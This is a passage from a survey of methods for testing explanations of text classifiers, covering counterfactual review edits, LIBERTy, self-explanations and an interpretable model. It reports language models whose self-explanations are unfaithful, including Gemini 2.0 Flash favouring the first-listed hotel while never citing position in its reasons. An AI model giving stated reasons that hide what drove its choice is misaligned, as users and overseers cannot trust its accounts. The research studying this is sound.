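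The last two rows suggest that BERT also used opinions about other aspects. Accuracy was still 78.1% with the target opinion masked, and fell to 72.8% when the other opinions were masked too. In "Great food and the prices are very reasonable", for example, masking "great" leaves praise of the prices, which happens to give the right label for the food.

This evidence is indirect, because the retrained classifiers may rely on different words from the original classifier. The drop from 90.1% to 87.5% when the other opinions become visible is also ambiguous, because words like "food" and "prices" were hidden from those classifiers, which may have been unable to match each opinion to its aspect. A more direct test is to change the opinion about one aspect and check how an already trained classifier's prediction changes.

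### Restaurant reviews with one aspect changed

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) introduced a data set for tests of this kind. Paid crowdworkers rewrote 2,299 restaurant reviews from OpenTable. Each worker changed one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) to positive, negative or not mentioned, and tried to leave everything else unchanged. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five workers then judged every aspect of each text, and five gave it an overall rating of one to five stars. In 99% of the edits, the majority found that the aspect had the intended value.

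In one pair, "The food was average, but the service was terrible" became "The food was above average, but the service was terrible", and the majority rating rose from two stars to three.

The classifiers in the main experiments predict the overall rating, so all four aspects are legitimate evidence. The question for an explanation is how much each one matters. Abraham and colleagues define the effect of an aspect on a classifier *f* as

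effect = *f*(edited review) − *f*(original review)

Since *f* gives a probability for each star rating, the effect is a list of changes in probability. The next table converts these changes into predicted stars and averages them over many edits, for BERT and for the people who rated the reviews.

| Change from negative to positive | People's ratings | BERT's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Food | +1.84 | +1.90 |
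| Service | +0.98 | +1.42 |
| Ambiance | +0.93 | +1.27 |
| Noise | +0.72 | +0.75 |

The aspects had the same order of influence on BERT as on people, but service and ambiance affected BERT about 40% more strongly. One possible reason is that BERT learned to treat praise of the service as a sign of good food, since the two tend to appear together in ordinary reviews.

### The error of an explanation

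An explanation method has to estimate the effect without access to the edited review. Its error is the average distance between its estimates and the measured effects.

Suppose a classifier with three labels assigns "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" probabilities of 0.20 for negative, 0.50 for neutral and 0.30 for positive. It assigns "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter" probabilities of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80. The effect of changing the service from rude to friendly is the difference, (−0.15, −0.35, +0.50). The table compares three possible estimates with this effect.

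| Estimate | L2 distance | Cosine distance | Difference in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.15, −0.45, +0.60) | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| (−0.03, −0.07, +0.10) | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| (+0.15, +0.35, −0.50) | 1.26 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

Abraham and colleagues report three measures of the difference between two lists of numbers. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance between them. Cosine distance depends only on direction, so it does not penalize the second estimate for being five times too small. The difference in size ignores direction, so the third estimate gets a perfect score even though every sign is wrong.

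### Few methods beat a matched review

Their baseline estimates the effect of better service without a theory of how the classifier works. It finds a different original review whose four aspects already have the desired values, runs the classifier on it and subtracts the output for the review being explained. For the lobster review, the match might be a review praising another restaurant's pizza, atmosphere and staff.

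The table gives the errors for BERT with five star ratings, where lower is better.

| Method | How it estimates the effect | L2 | Cosine | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Subtracts two random sets of probabilities | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Matching | Uses another review with the desired aspects | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| CONEXP | Compares average outputs for reviews with each value | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
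| S-Learner | Fits a simple model from aspect labels to outputs, then changes one label | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| INLP | Removes linear traces of the aspect from the network's internal numbers | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| CausaLM | Trains a second network to forget the aspect | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| TCAV | Measures the slope of the output along an internal direction for the aspect | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
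| ConceptSHAP | Computes Shapley values for such directions | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |

S-Learner clearly beat matching on L2 distance. INLP beat matching by 0.01 on L2 distance and 0.02 on cosine distance, but these differences are within the variation between training runs. No method beat matching on size. Results varied somewhat between classifiers, and for GPT-2, S-Learner was at least as good as matching on all three measures.

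However, the methods did not have equal information. Matching and S-Learner use the direction of the change and predicted labels for all four aspects, while TCAV and ConceptSHAP use neither. If a method gives the same answer whether service improves or deteriorates, and the two changes have opposite effects, its cosine distance averages exactly 1.00 because the closer it is to one effect, the further it is from the other. This happens however well the method has located the aspect inside the network. INLP and CausaLM can only estimate the effect of removing an aspect from the review, so they are also at a disadvantage when the aspect changes from bad to good.

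S-Learner can credit one aspect with the effect of another that is correlated with it but unlabelled. This problem doesn't show up with the full labels in CEBaB. Suppose a classifier's output rises by 1.0 for each unit of food quality and 0.5 for each unit of service, and that the two have equal spread and a correlation of 0.6. If service is unlabelled, a linear fit will credit food with 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.3. In *MCCE*, Gao and Chen (2024) hid some of the labels to measure such errors. For BERT, S-Learner's L2 error was 1.10 with one aspect hidden and 1.29 with two.

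Their own method adds variables computed from the text that are uncorrelated with the labelled aspects, and had errors of 0.99 and 1.02. But adding uncorrelated variables to an ordinary linear fit leaves the coefficient for food at 1.3, so the improvement probably comes from predicting the rest of the output better rather than from removing the bias.

### Explanations that learn from edits or write their own

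CEBaB's training reviews also come with edits, and an explanation method can learn from them. In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) trained a second network, the proxy, to produce the same output as the classifier when given a review, and to produce the classifier's output for the edited version when given the original review plus a special token meaning "make the service positive". After training, the proxy can predict the effect of a change without an edited review.

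Wu and colleagues trained one version of the proxy on 19,684 pairs with edits written by people, and a second on 74,574 pairs in which another review with the right aspect values replaced the edit. Both versions gave the best results on CEBaB at the time. The proxy also predicted ratings about as well as the original classifier, so they suggest using it as a replacement. This would avoid the question of whether the proxy describes the original correctly. If the original is kept, every classifier needs its own proxy, and a proxy can predict a classifier's responses accurately while computing them differently.

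In *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) generated edits when an explanation was needed by asking ChatGPT to change one aspect of a review and keep the others fixed. They then ran the classifier on the result. The explanation is computed the same way as the measurement in the test, except that ChatGPT writes the edits. The table gives the explanation's error, averaged over the three distances and five classifiers, for one substitute text and for the average of ten.

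| Source of the substitute text | One text | Ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| T5, trained on CEBaB's human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT, with three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT, no examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Matching by a specially trained network | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Matching from CEBaB | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random review with the desired value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Generated edits had about half the error of the original matching baseline. An edit keeps the rest of the review, whereas a matched review differs in length, style and everything else the four labels don't cover. Averaging over ten matched reviews cancels some of those differences.

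The best editor was T5, a far smaller model than ChatGPT. It was trained on edits made for the same data set, so it may have done well partly by matching the writing style of CEBaB's workers.

Gat and colleagues also proposed a less demanding criterion, order-faithfulness, which requires an explanation to rank one change above another exactly when the first has the larger effect. Suppose more experience raises a job applicant's chance of a recommendation by 0.3 and more education raises it by 0.2. An explanation that scores experience 9 and education 4 ranks them correctly, although neither score estimates an effect. The criterion can therefore be applied to methods whose scores have no natural unit.

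### Counterfactuals from a known recipe

The crowdworkers who edited CEBaB's reviews could not know what a reviewer would have written if, for example, the waiter had been friendlier. The whole review might have been different. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) argue in *LIBERTy* that CEBaB therefore measures explanations against an approximation. They add that its reviews are short and simple, and that its four aspects do not influence one another. They instead generate every text with a procedure they defined themselves, which also determines the edited version.

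The recipe is a set of equations that sets each attribute of an imaginary person from other attributes and random noise. In a data set of interviews with nurses, one equation is

department = round(0.5 × gender + 0.4 × race + 0.4 + noise)

Men are coded 1 and women 0 for gender, African American nurses are coded 0 for race, and the departments include intensive care (1) and psychiatry (2). If the noise is 0.8, an African American man gets 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.7, which rounds to 2, psychiatry. To generate the counterfactual, Toker and colleagues change the gender, keep the noise and recalculate everything that depends on gender. The result is now 1.2, which rounds to 1, so the woman works in intensive care.

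GPT-4o then writes both interviews. For each one, it receives the attributes, the same outline and the same few facts about the nurse's life, but not the equations. Random variation in its wording is switched off.

The three data sets contain texts of 311 to 351 words on average:

| Data set | Text | Prediction | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interview with a nurse | No violence, verbal or physical violence | 1,317 |
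| Disease | Post on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | 932 |
| Job applications | Personal statement | Not recommended, potential hire or recommended | 998 |

Toker and colleagues explained five classifiers. They trained DeBERTa, T5 and a small Qwen model on the generated texts, and gave Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o only instructions. The table shows average results for explanations of single texts. Error is the mean of the three distances. Without ties, random signs would give an order-faithfulness of about 0.5.

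| Method | Error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Edits by Gemini | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Matching on predicted attributes | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching on general similarity of the texts | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching with a network trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| LEACE, which erases an attribute inside the network (disease only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Every form of matching now outperforms edits by a language model, reversing the ranking from CEBaB. The best method finds similar texts with a DeBERTa network trained to predict the same label. Its error was only 0.16 when the classifier was also DeBERTa, but for GPT-4o it was 0.48, a little below the 0.53 for matching on predicted attributes.

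Toker and colleagues conclude that language models did well on CEBaB because they edit text the way people do. On LIBERTy, an editor would have to guess that changing a nurse's gender also moves her to another department. A smaller comparison on job applications partly supports this. Gemini's error was 0.54 when prompted to keep all other attributes fixed, and 0.57 when the prompt named the attributes that might change as a result. The second prompt describes the recipe more accurately, but Gemini still had no access to the equations or the noise.

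Knock-on changes cannot fully explain the results, though. In the disease data, the only symptoms that influence another are light sensitivity and nasal congestion, which can both worsen a headache. Gemini should therefore have had the least to guess there, but its results were the worst of the three, with an error of 0.67 and an order-faithfulness of 0.36.

The pairs also show how sensitive each classifier is to an attribute. For gender in job applications, the total change in probability was 0.43 for DeBERTa and 0.21 for GPT-4o, compared with the 0.37 implied by the recipe. Toker and colleagues attribute the low sensitivity of some language models to training against bias. But GPT-4o had not been given the data in which gender affected the outcome, so there was little reason to expect it to reproduce that effect. GPT-4o's sensitivity to race in the nurse interviews was 0.72, the highest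 of the five classifiers.

### Edits that change more than one thing

Every test of this kind assumes that the two texts differ only as intended. CEBaB includes two edits of the same review, one meant to make the ambiance negative ("We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!") and one meant to leave the ambiance out ("We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!"). Most judges agreed that the first was negative about ambiance and the second did not mention it, so the pair passed the check. But the texts also give opposite opinions of the whole visit, and their majority ratings are one star and five stars, whereas removing a complaint about ambiance raised ratings by 0.91 stars on average. In another pair, "this is a HOTEL restaurant" became "this is an extremely loud restaurant", which adds the noise but also drops the remark about the hotel.

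Checking the labels for all four aspects reveals many bad edits, but not changes to anything outside the four. Abraham and colleagues also collected 176 pairs of edits, each pair made to the same review with the same goal. In most pairs, the two ratings differed by no more than one star. That is reassuring for averages over many reviews, but one star is about the size of the whole effect of service.

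An edit that changes more than the intended aspect makes accurate explanations score worse. Suppose a worker rewrites a review to describe better service but also makes the wording livelier. The better service raises the classifier's probability of a positive label by 0.5, and the livelier wording adds another 0.1. The measured effect is 0.6, so a method that correctly estimates the effect of service as 0.5 is given an error of 0.1. A method that uses a language model to write the edit, and livens up the wording in the same way, is given no error.

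Language models make such mistakes too. In an illustration by Gat and colleagues, a request to improve the service in the lobster review produces "Excellent lobster and rude waiter", which removes the decor and leaves the waiter rude. When they trained their matching network on ChatGPT's edits, they used classifiers for each aspect to discard edits that had changed the wrong one. Without this filter, the network learned to rank faulty edits above sound matches. They also built a test from tweets, for which GPT-4 wrote the reference edits. When asked to turn a teenage girl into a farmer, GPT-4 replaced "OMG" with "Gosh" and "stepmom" with "ma", so the writer no longer sounds much like a teenager.

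LIBERTy's texts also contain unplanned changes, because GPT-4o writes the second text from scratch. In one published pair, only the nurse's gender and department were supposed to differ, but the original nurse first trained as a registered nurse and later became a licensed practical nurse, while the counterfactual nurse trained as a practical nurse from the start. Thirteen annotators rated the pairs 4.44 out of 5 on average for how plausible they were as an original and its counterfactual. They could find or infer 94% of the intended attributes in the texts overall, but only 85% in the job applications.

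Another problem is that LIBERTy's planned knock-on changes can make a correct explanation count as wrong. If a classifier ignores gender completely and predicts violence from the nurse's department, changing the gender in LIBERTy can also change the department, and therefore the classifier's output. The test then assigns an effect to gender, so an explanation that correctly gives gender a score of zero counts as wrong. Whether to count such knock-on effects resembles the earlier choice between two versions of the Shapley value, only one of which assigned importance to body mass index in a model that never used it. LIBERTy's test suits someone who wants to know how predictions would differ if the person had been different, but checking whether the classifier reacts to the words "I'm male" requires an edit that changes only those words.

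### From aspects to words

Even a perfect edit measures only how much an aspect affects the output, not which words the classifier relied on. In the lobster example, the edit to the waiter's description changed "but" to "and" and "rude" to "friendly", which raised the probability of a positive label by 0.50. The classifier may have responded mainly to "but", which often introduces a complaint. An explanation that marks "but" and one that marks "rude" could then give the same estimate for the effect of service and get the same score.

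Wu and colleagues' second type of proxy can connect aspects with words. It holds the information about each aspect in a designated part of the network, and integrated gradients can show which words influence the output through that part. The results describe the proxy, however, and the original classifier may have used other words.

One can also split the measured effect between the changed words by substituting each one separately. Suppose the probability of a positive label is 0.30 for the original, 0.35 with only "and" substituted, 0.70 with only "friendly" substituted and 0.80 with both. Averaging over the two orders of substitution, as the Shapley value does, gives "and" a share of 0.075 and "friendly" a share of 0.425, which add up to the full effect of 0.50. This works only if the texts with a single substitution make sense, and "Excellent lobster and decor, but friendly waiter" reads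 strangely.

Testing whether a classifier uses the wrong aspect of a review is simpler, because it does not require knowing which words are responsible. If a classifier is supposed to rate only the service, its output should stay nearly the same when an edit changes only what the review says about the food. A large change would show that the classifier uses remarks about food.

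## Large language models as classifiers and as explainers, 2023 to 2026

A developer who wants to classify what a review says about one aspect of a product, such as its smell, no longer has to train a classifier. They can give a general language model the review and an instruction to answer "positive" or "negative" about that aspect. The model generates the label as it would any other text, and it processes the instruction as well as the review. The developer can also ask it to quote the words behind its answer. These differences make it harder to say what an explanation explains.

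### Which output the scores explain

An ordinary sentiment classifier divides probability among the possible labels only, whereas a language model divides it among all the thousands of tokens in its vocabulary, including "mixed" and "the". Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.60, "negative" 0.20 and everything else 0.20, and that deleting one word of the review changes these to 0.45, 0.15 and 0.40. A deletion test gives the word a score of 0.15, even though deleting it only made the model less likely to output either label and left "positive" three times as likely as "negative". Explaining the difference between the two labels' logits avoids this problem.

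Nguyen recommends stating five choices with every set of scores and calls these choices an attribution contract. The table shows them for an ordinary classifier and for a prompted language model.

| Choice | Ordinary classifier | Prompted language model |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The class | The label, or a longer answer that contains it |
| Score to explain | Log-probability of the class | Logit, probability or log-probability of the output, or its lead over another label |
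| What stays fixed | Nothing | Possibly the instruction and any text the model has already written |
| Process | One calculation | One calculation per generated token |
| What can receive credit | The input text | The review alone, or also the instruction and the model's own words |

In Nguyen's experiment with OLMoE, a small open model, it made a large difference whether words the model had generated could receive credit. On 120 factual questions, integrated gradients gave 29% of the total attribution to those words, 25% to the question, 10% to the general instructions and 36% to the formatting tokens of the chat. When Nguyen held the generated words fixed so that only the prompt could receive credit, the ranking within the prompt also changed, and nearly half of the top five tokens were different. The choice of score mattered about as much, since rankings based on the probability and the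 log-probability of the same token had a correlation of only 0.47.

When a model writes out its reasoning before giving a label, an attribution method may credit the model's own words instead of the text being classified. For example, once a model has written "the aroma is unpleasant, so the rating is", the label "negative" is nearly certain, and the method may mark "unpleasant" in that sentence instead of the complaint in the review. This doesn't mean the review didn't matter. If the method holds that sentence fixed, it credits the review only for what the review adds beyond it. Measuring the review's full influence requires explaining the probability of the reasoning and the label together. The problem doesn't arise when the model's whole answer is a one-token label, because there are no earlier generated words to share the credit.

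A prompted model also needs some way to represent a missing word. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, treat the word as unknown instead of deleting it. Their score for a prompt token is

*A* = log [*P*(response | full prompt) / *P*(response | prompt with that token unknown)]

The denominator is the label's average probability over every token that could fill the gap, weighted by how likely the model considers each token given the rest of the prompt. Suppose the probability of "positive" is 0.9 when the gap contains praise and 0.1 when it contains a complaint. If both are equally likely, the average is 0.5, and a word of praise scores log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59. If the rest of the review makes praise 90% likely, the average is 0.82 and the score falls to 0.09. A word that is predictable from context therefore gets a low score, even if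 the prediction depends on it.

### Keeping equal amounts of text

Huang and Chan found that soft deletion has a bias: it keeps more text for methods with higher average scores. This bias can affect even methods that rank the words identically. Suppose one method gives four words scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.81, 0.25, 0.16 and 0.04. A sufficiency test that treats each score as the chance of keeping the word keeps an average of 2 words for the first method and 1.26 for the second.

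Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average reaches a target π:

(1/*m*) Σ *sᵢ*^α = π

Here *m* is the number of tokens. For a target of 0.5, α is 1 for the first method and 0.5 for the second, which makes the second set of scores identical to the first. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 5% to 95% and take the area under the resulting curve.

The correction was necessary. On film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, random scores kept 80 tokens on average and integrated gradients kept 18. Without the correction, random scores did better on sufficiency, with 0.132 against 0.089 for integrated gradients (higher is better in this version). With the correction, random scores came last of nine on sufficiency in all three classification tasks, for both Llama and Mistral 7B.

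The results for comprehensiveness were much less reassuring, with random scores ranking first of nine for one model and second for the other on the short film-review sentences of SST2. Using equal amounts of text makes the comparison fair, but the test itself has two possible problems. Huang and Chan remove a token by setting its embedding to zero, which may not resemble any natural input. They also measure the change in probability over the whole vocabulary, so a shift from "positive" to an irrelevant word can count as much as a shift to "negative".

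### Asking the model for its evidence

A language model can also explain its own predictions. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, tested three kinds of self-explanation. For sentiment, they asked a model to list the most important words in a review, "such that without these words the sentiment can not be determined", to blank out the important words itself, or to reverse the review's sentiment with as few changes as possible.

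They then gave the altered review to the same model in a new conversation. A word list or a blanked-out review passed if the model could no longer classify the text, so the prompt allowed "unknown" as an answer. An edit passed if the model gave the opposite label. The new conversation matters because in the old one the model might give that label just because the request had mentioned it. The check needs no probabilities or gradients, so it also works on models that users can reach only through a company's interface.

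Madsen and colleagues applied the check to open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. On film reviews, edits were the most faithful kind of explanation for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral and blanked-out reviews for Falcon 40B. Faithfulness also varied by task. For the largest Llama 2, edits were faithful only on the film reviews, while word lists were faithful only on a test of whether one text follows from another and on a set of simple reasoning questions. Madsen and colleagues conclude that people should not trust self-explanations in general. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) mainly uses the same check on the same three kinds of explanation.

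Passing the check is only limited evidence that a model has listed the right words. If "excellent" alone determines the predicted sentiment, the list "excellent, film, actor" passes as easily as "excellent". A model might also answer "unknown" because a review is full of blanks, whichever words are missing. Removing an equal number of random words would test for this, much as *ICE* does for attributions. Removing the same number of words chosen by LIME would show whether the model's own list was better than LIME's. Madsen and colleagues (2024) mainly compare kinds of self-explanation, so they do not answer that question.

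A model could also pass without any information about its own workings. Madsen and colleagues point out that it might imitate people both when it classifies a review and when it explains the label. Its explanations would then fit its behaviour because both resemble human behaviour. That may be good enough for someone who wants to know which words matter, but it gives no reason to expect a correct explanation when the model relies on something a person would not.

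*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) repeated the editing test on ERASER's film reviews and sentence pairs, using ten newer open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families with 1 billion to just over 70 billion parameters. Larger models' edits changed their own predictions more often. The rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in size, which would add up to more than 70 points between the smallest and largest models. Larger models also made more of their edits inside the passages that annotators had marked as evidence.

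Part of this improvement may come from better writing rather than better self-explanation. A capable model can reverse the sentiment of almost any review by adding a phrase such as "but I hated it", without changing the words behind its original prediction. Such an edit shows that the added words can change the label, but not that the model has identified the evidence for its original prediction.

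Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the model to identify its main evidence before editing. The edits became smaller and agreed better with the human marks, but they changed the prediction less often. A developer who chose the prompt with the more sensible-looking edits would therefore have chosen the less faithful one. In 12 of 20 settings, the best prompt simply asked for the edit in the same conversation as the original prediction.

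### Llama 3.1 on the beer and hotel reviews

In an appendix to their work on selectors and attackers, Liu and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B produce both a label and the text that supports it. They gave one version two worked examples in the prompt and trained the other further on the class labels, without any marked evidence. The table compares both versions with small recurrent selector-predictor models that select about 10% of the text, using F1 against human-marked evidence.

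| Model | Appearance | Smell | Palate | Location | Service | Cleanliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, two examples | 15.7 | 20.6 | 16.4 | 51.6 | 48.3 | 41.1 |
| Llama, further training | 60.2 | 59.8 | 50.4 | 46.8 | 53.3 | 39.9 |
| Lei and colleagues' type with attacker | 57.8 | 66.6 | 62.0 | 51.7 | 47.1 | 36.4 |
| FR with attacker | 57.7 | 66.9 | 62.6 | 57.3 | 47.7 | 39.4 |

On the beer reviews, Llama with two examples did no better than chance. Its precision for appearance was 15.4%, below the 18.5% expected from random words. One published answer about a beer's appearance described the overall tone of the review and quoted praise such as "nice bitter dry aftertaste". On the hotel reviews, the same method had a precision of 39% to 46%, compared with 9% to 12% expected from random words. Llama could evidently find text about an aspect, so its failure on beer may have come from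 the prompt or the examples.

Liu and colleagues did not control how much text Llama quoted, but its precision and recall imply that, after further training, it quoted about 9% to 11% of the text in the beer reviews. The small models that selected 10% of the text are therefore a fair comparison. Llama scored slightly higher than those models on appearance and clearly lower on smell and palate. The small models' higher appearance scores when selecting 20% of the text come largely from higher recall.

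These scores are weak evidence of what either system used. Unlike the predictor in a selector-predictor model, Llama had access to the whole review throughout. The requested format also put the label before the quotation, and because Llama generates text from left to right, the quotation could not have influenced the label. If the quotation came first, it could influence the label, but so could the rest of the review.

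The words one system selects cannot be used to explain the other system's prediction. If FR and Llama both select "murky honey" for the same appearance label, Llama's label may still depend on other words, such as "low head". When Llama's output did not follow the requested format, Liu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo to extract the quoted words and scored them as Llama's own.

Further training also left about half of Llama's answers on two of the hotel tasks without a positive or negative label, so Liu and colleagues did not report its accuracy. Text quoted in such an answer may match the human marks, but the answer contains no prediction for that text to explain.

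### What models say about choosing a hotel

All the results above come from open models with at most about 70 billion parameters. Gradients and attention weights are unavailable for most frontier models, but researchers can still change the input and record the answer, as Toker and colleagues did with GPT-4o for *LIBERTy*. Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) did this with twelve models in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, including small open models, older commercial ones, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

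Baig and colleagues studied choices rather than text classification, but their experiment has the same structure as a review with several aspects. Each prompt described a traveller and five invented hotels, and the model had to recommend one and give a reason. The researchers randomly varied seven attributes and the order of the hotels. The difference in how often models chose hotels with and without an attribute therefore measures its average effect. To compare these eight factors, the researchers divided the largest effect of each factor by the sum of the largest effects of all eight.

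| Attribute | Largest effect on being chosen | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Guest rating | 31.6 points | 35.7% |
| Price | 30.0 points | 33.8% |
| Environmental certificate | 11.6 points | 13.1% |
| Number of reviews | 8.3 points | 9.4% |
| Position in the list | 3.7 points | 4.1% |
| Chain or independent | 1.8 points | 2.0% |
| Date of latest review | 1.6 points | 1.7% |
| Management responds to reviews | 0.1 points | 0.1% |

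They then counted how often each attribute appeared in the models' reasons. For every model, attributes with more influence tended to appear more often, with rank correlations between 0.59 and 0.85. But list position appeared in no more than 0.7% of any model's reasons, and the number of reviews also seldom appeared.

Leaving position out of the stated reasons is a serious omission especially for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which favoured the first hotel by about 26 points. Order had almost no effect on most of the other models, so leaving it out of their reasons was close to accurate. Averaged over twelve models, the first hotel led the rest by 2.9 points, and Gemini 2.0 Flash accounts for about 2.2 of those points.

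Whether the hotel belonged to a chain was mentioned in 55% of one model's reasons, although it had little effect on the model's choices on average. This mismatch is harder to interpret because the effect varied. Belonging to a chain made no detectable difference for business travellers but counted against a hotel when the travellers cared about the environment, so an average over all travellers understates its influence on some choices. A reason may also mention the chain only to describe the chosen hotel.

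The models normally named their choice before the reason. When Baig and colleagues reversed the order, no effect changed by more than 0.8 points, so the choices depended on nearly the same factors. These figures are all averages, however, and a model whose reasons match its average behaviour can still give the wrong reason for a particular choice. Checking a single recommendation would require changing the attribute named in the reason and asking the model again.

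### Training a model to make its explanations predictive

Researchers can also try to train a model that is easier to explain, instead of testing explanations of a finished one. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs. Nguyen, a co-author of the paper, works at Guide Labs.

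They require two things of a faithful explanation. Its scores must predict how the output will change before anyone alters the input or the model:

|actual change − predicted change| ≤ ξ

where ξ is the allowed error. The model's training must also have included alterations of that kind, so that the test does not depend on its reaction to strange inputs. Steerling learns to fill in masked tokens in texts with anything from none to all of their tokens masked. A review with missing words is therefore a familiar input, as it was for the BERT models that Hase and colleagues trained on fragments.

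Attribution scores can mispredict the effect of removing a word even when the model was trained on masked text. Steerling scores input tokens with integrated gradients, using the mask token as the baseline. In the toy classifier for "not good", integrated gradients gave "not" a score of −1.5, which implies that removing the word would raise the output by 1.5, but the actual rise is 3. Training the classifier on masked text would not correct this error, because the method divides the joint effect of "not" and "good" between the two words, while deleting "not" removes the whole effect. The method also computes gradients at inputs halfway between a word and the mask token, which never occur in training.

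Nguyen tested whether Steerling's token scores add up to the total change in output, as integrated gradients should. The version trained to follow instructions still had an error of 13% with 2,048 steps. But Nguyen used a baseline of zeros instead of the mask token, so the figure may not apply to the setting Guide Labs recommends.

Steerling provides a stronger guarantee about concepts, such as a topic or a tone. In its final steps, it computes each output token's logit as a sum of contributions from concepts plus a remainder. If a review's logit for "positive" is 4.0 and a concept for pleasant smells contributes 1.5, removing that contribution at this point lowers the logit to exactly 2.5. The guarantee does not cover the review's words, because earlier layers combine information from many tokens before the model computes the concepts.

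Many of the concepts also have no human description. The model uses about 33,000 named concepts and others that it learned without labels. Madsen and colleagues (2026) attribute 89% of the logits' total magnitude after the final stage of training to concepts, but this figure includes both kinds. It would be the same if named concepts contributed only 11% and unnamed concepts 78%, in which case a reader could interpret only the 11%.

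Steerling averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks after this training, compared with 55.4% for Llama 3 8B. Steerling had much less training than Llama, so the gap may not be a result of making the model easier to explain. In smaller experiments, adding the concepts reduced performance slightly, and the drop did not grow with training compute.

The paper's four measures of interpretability cover whether the model detects concepts, whether the named and unnamed concepts overlap, how much the concepts contribute and whether their names fit. None compares an input token's score with the effect of masking that token. Steerling is well suited to this test because its training includes masking, and the test would show directly how well the marked words predict the model's behaviour.
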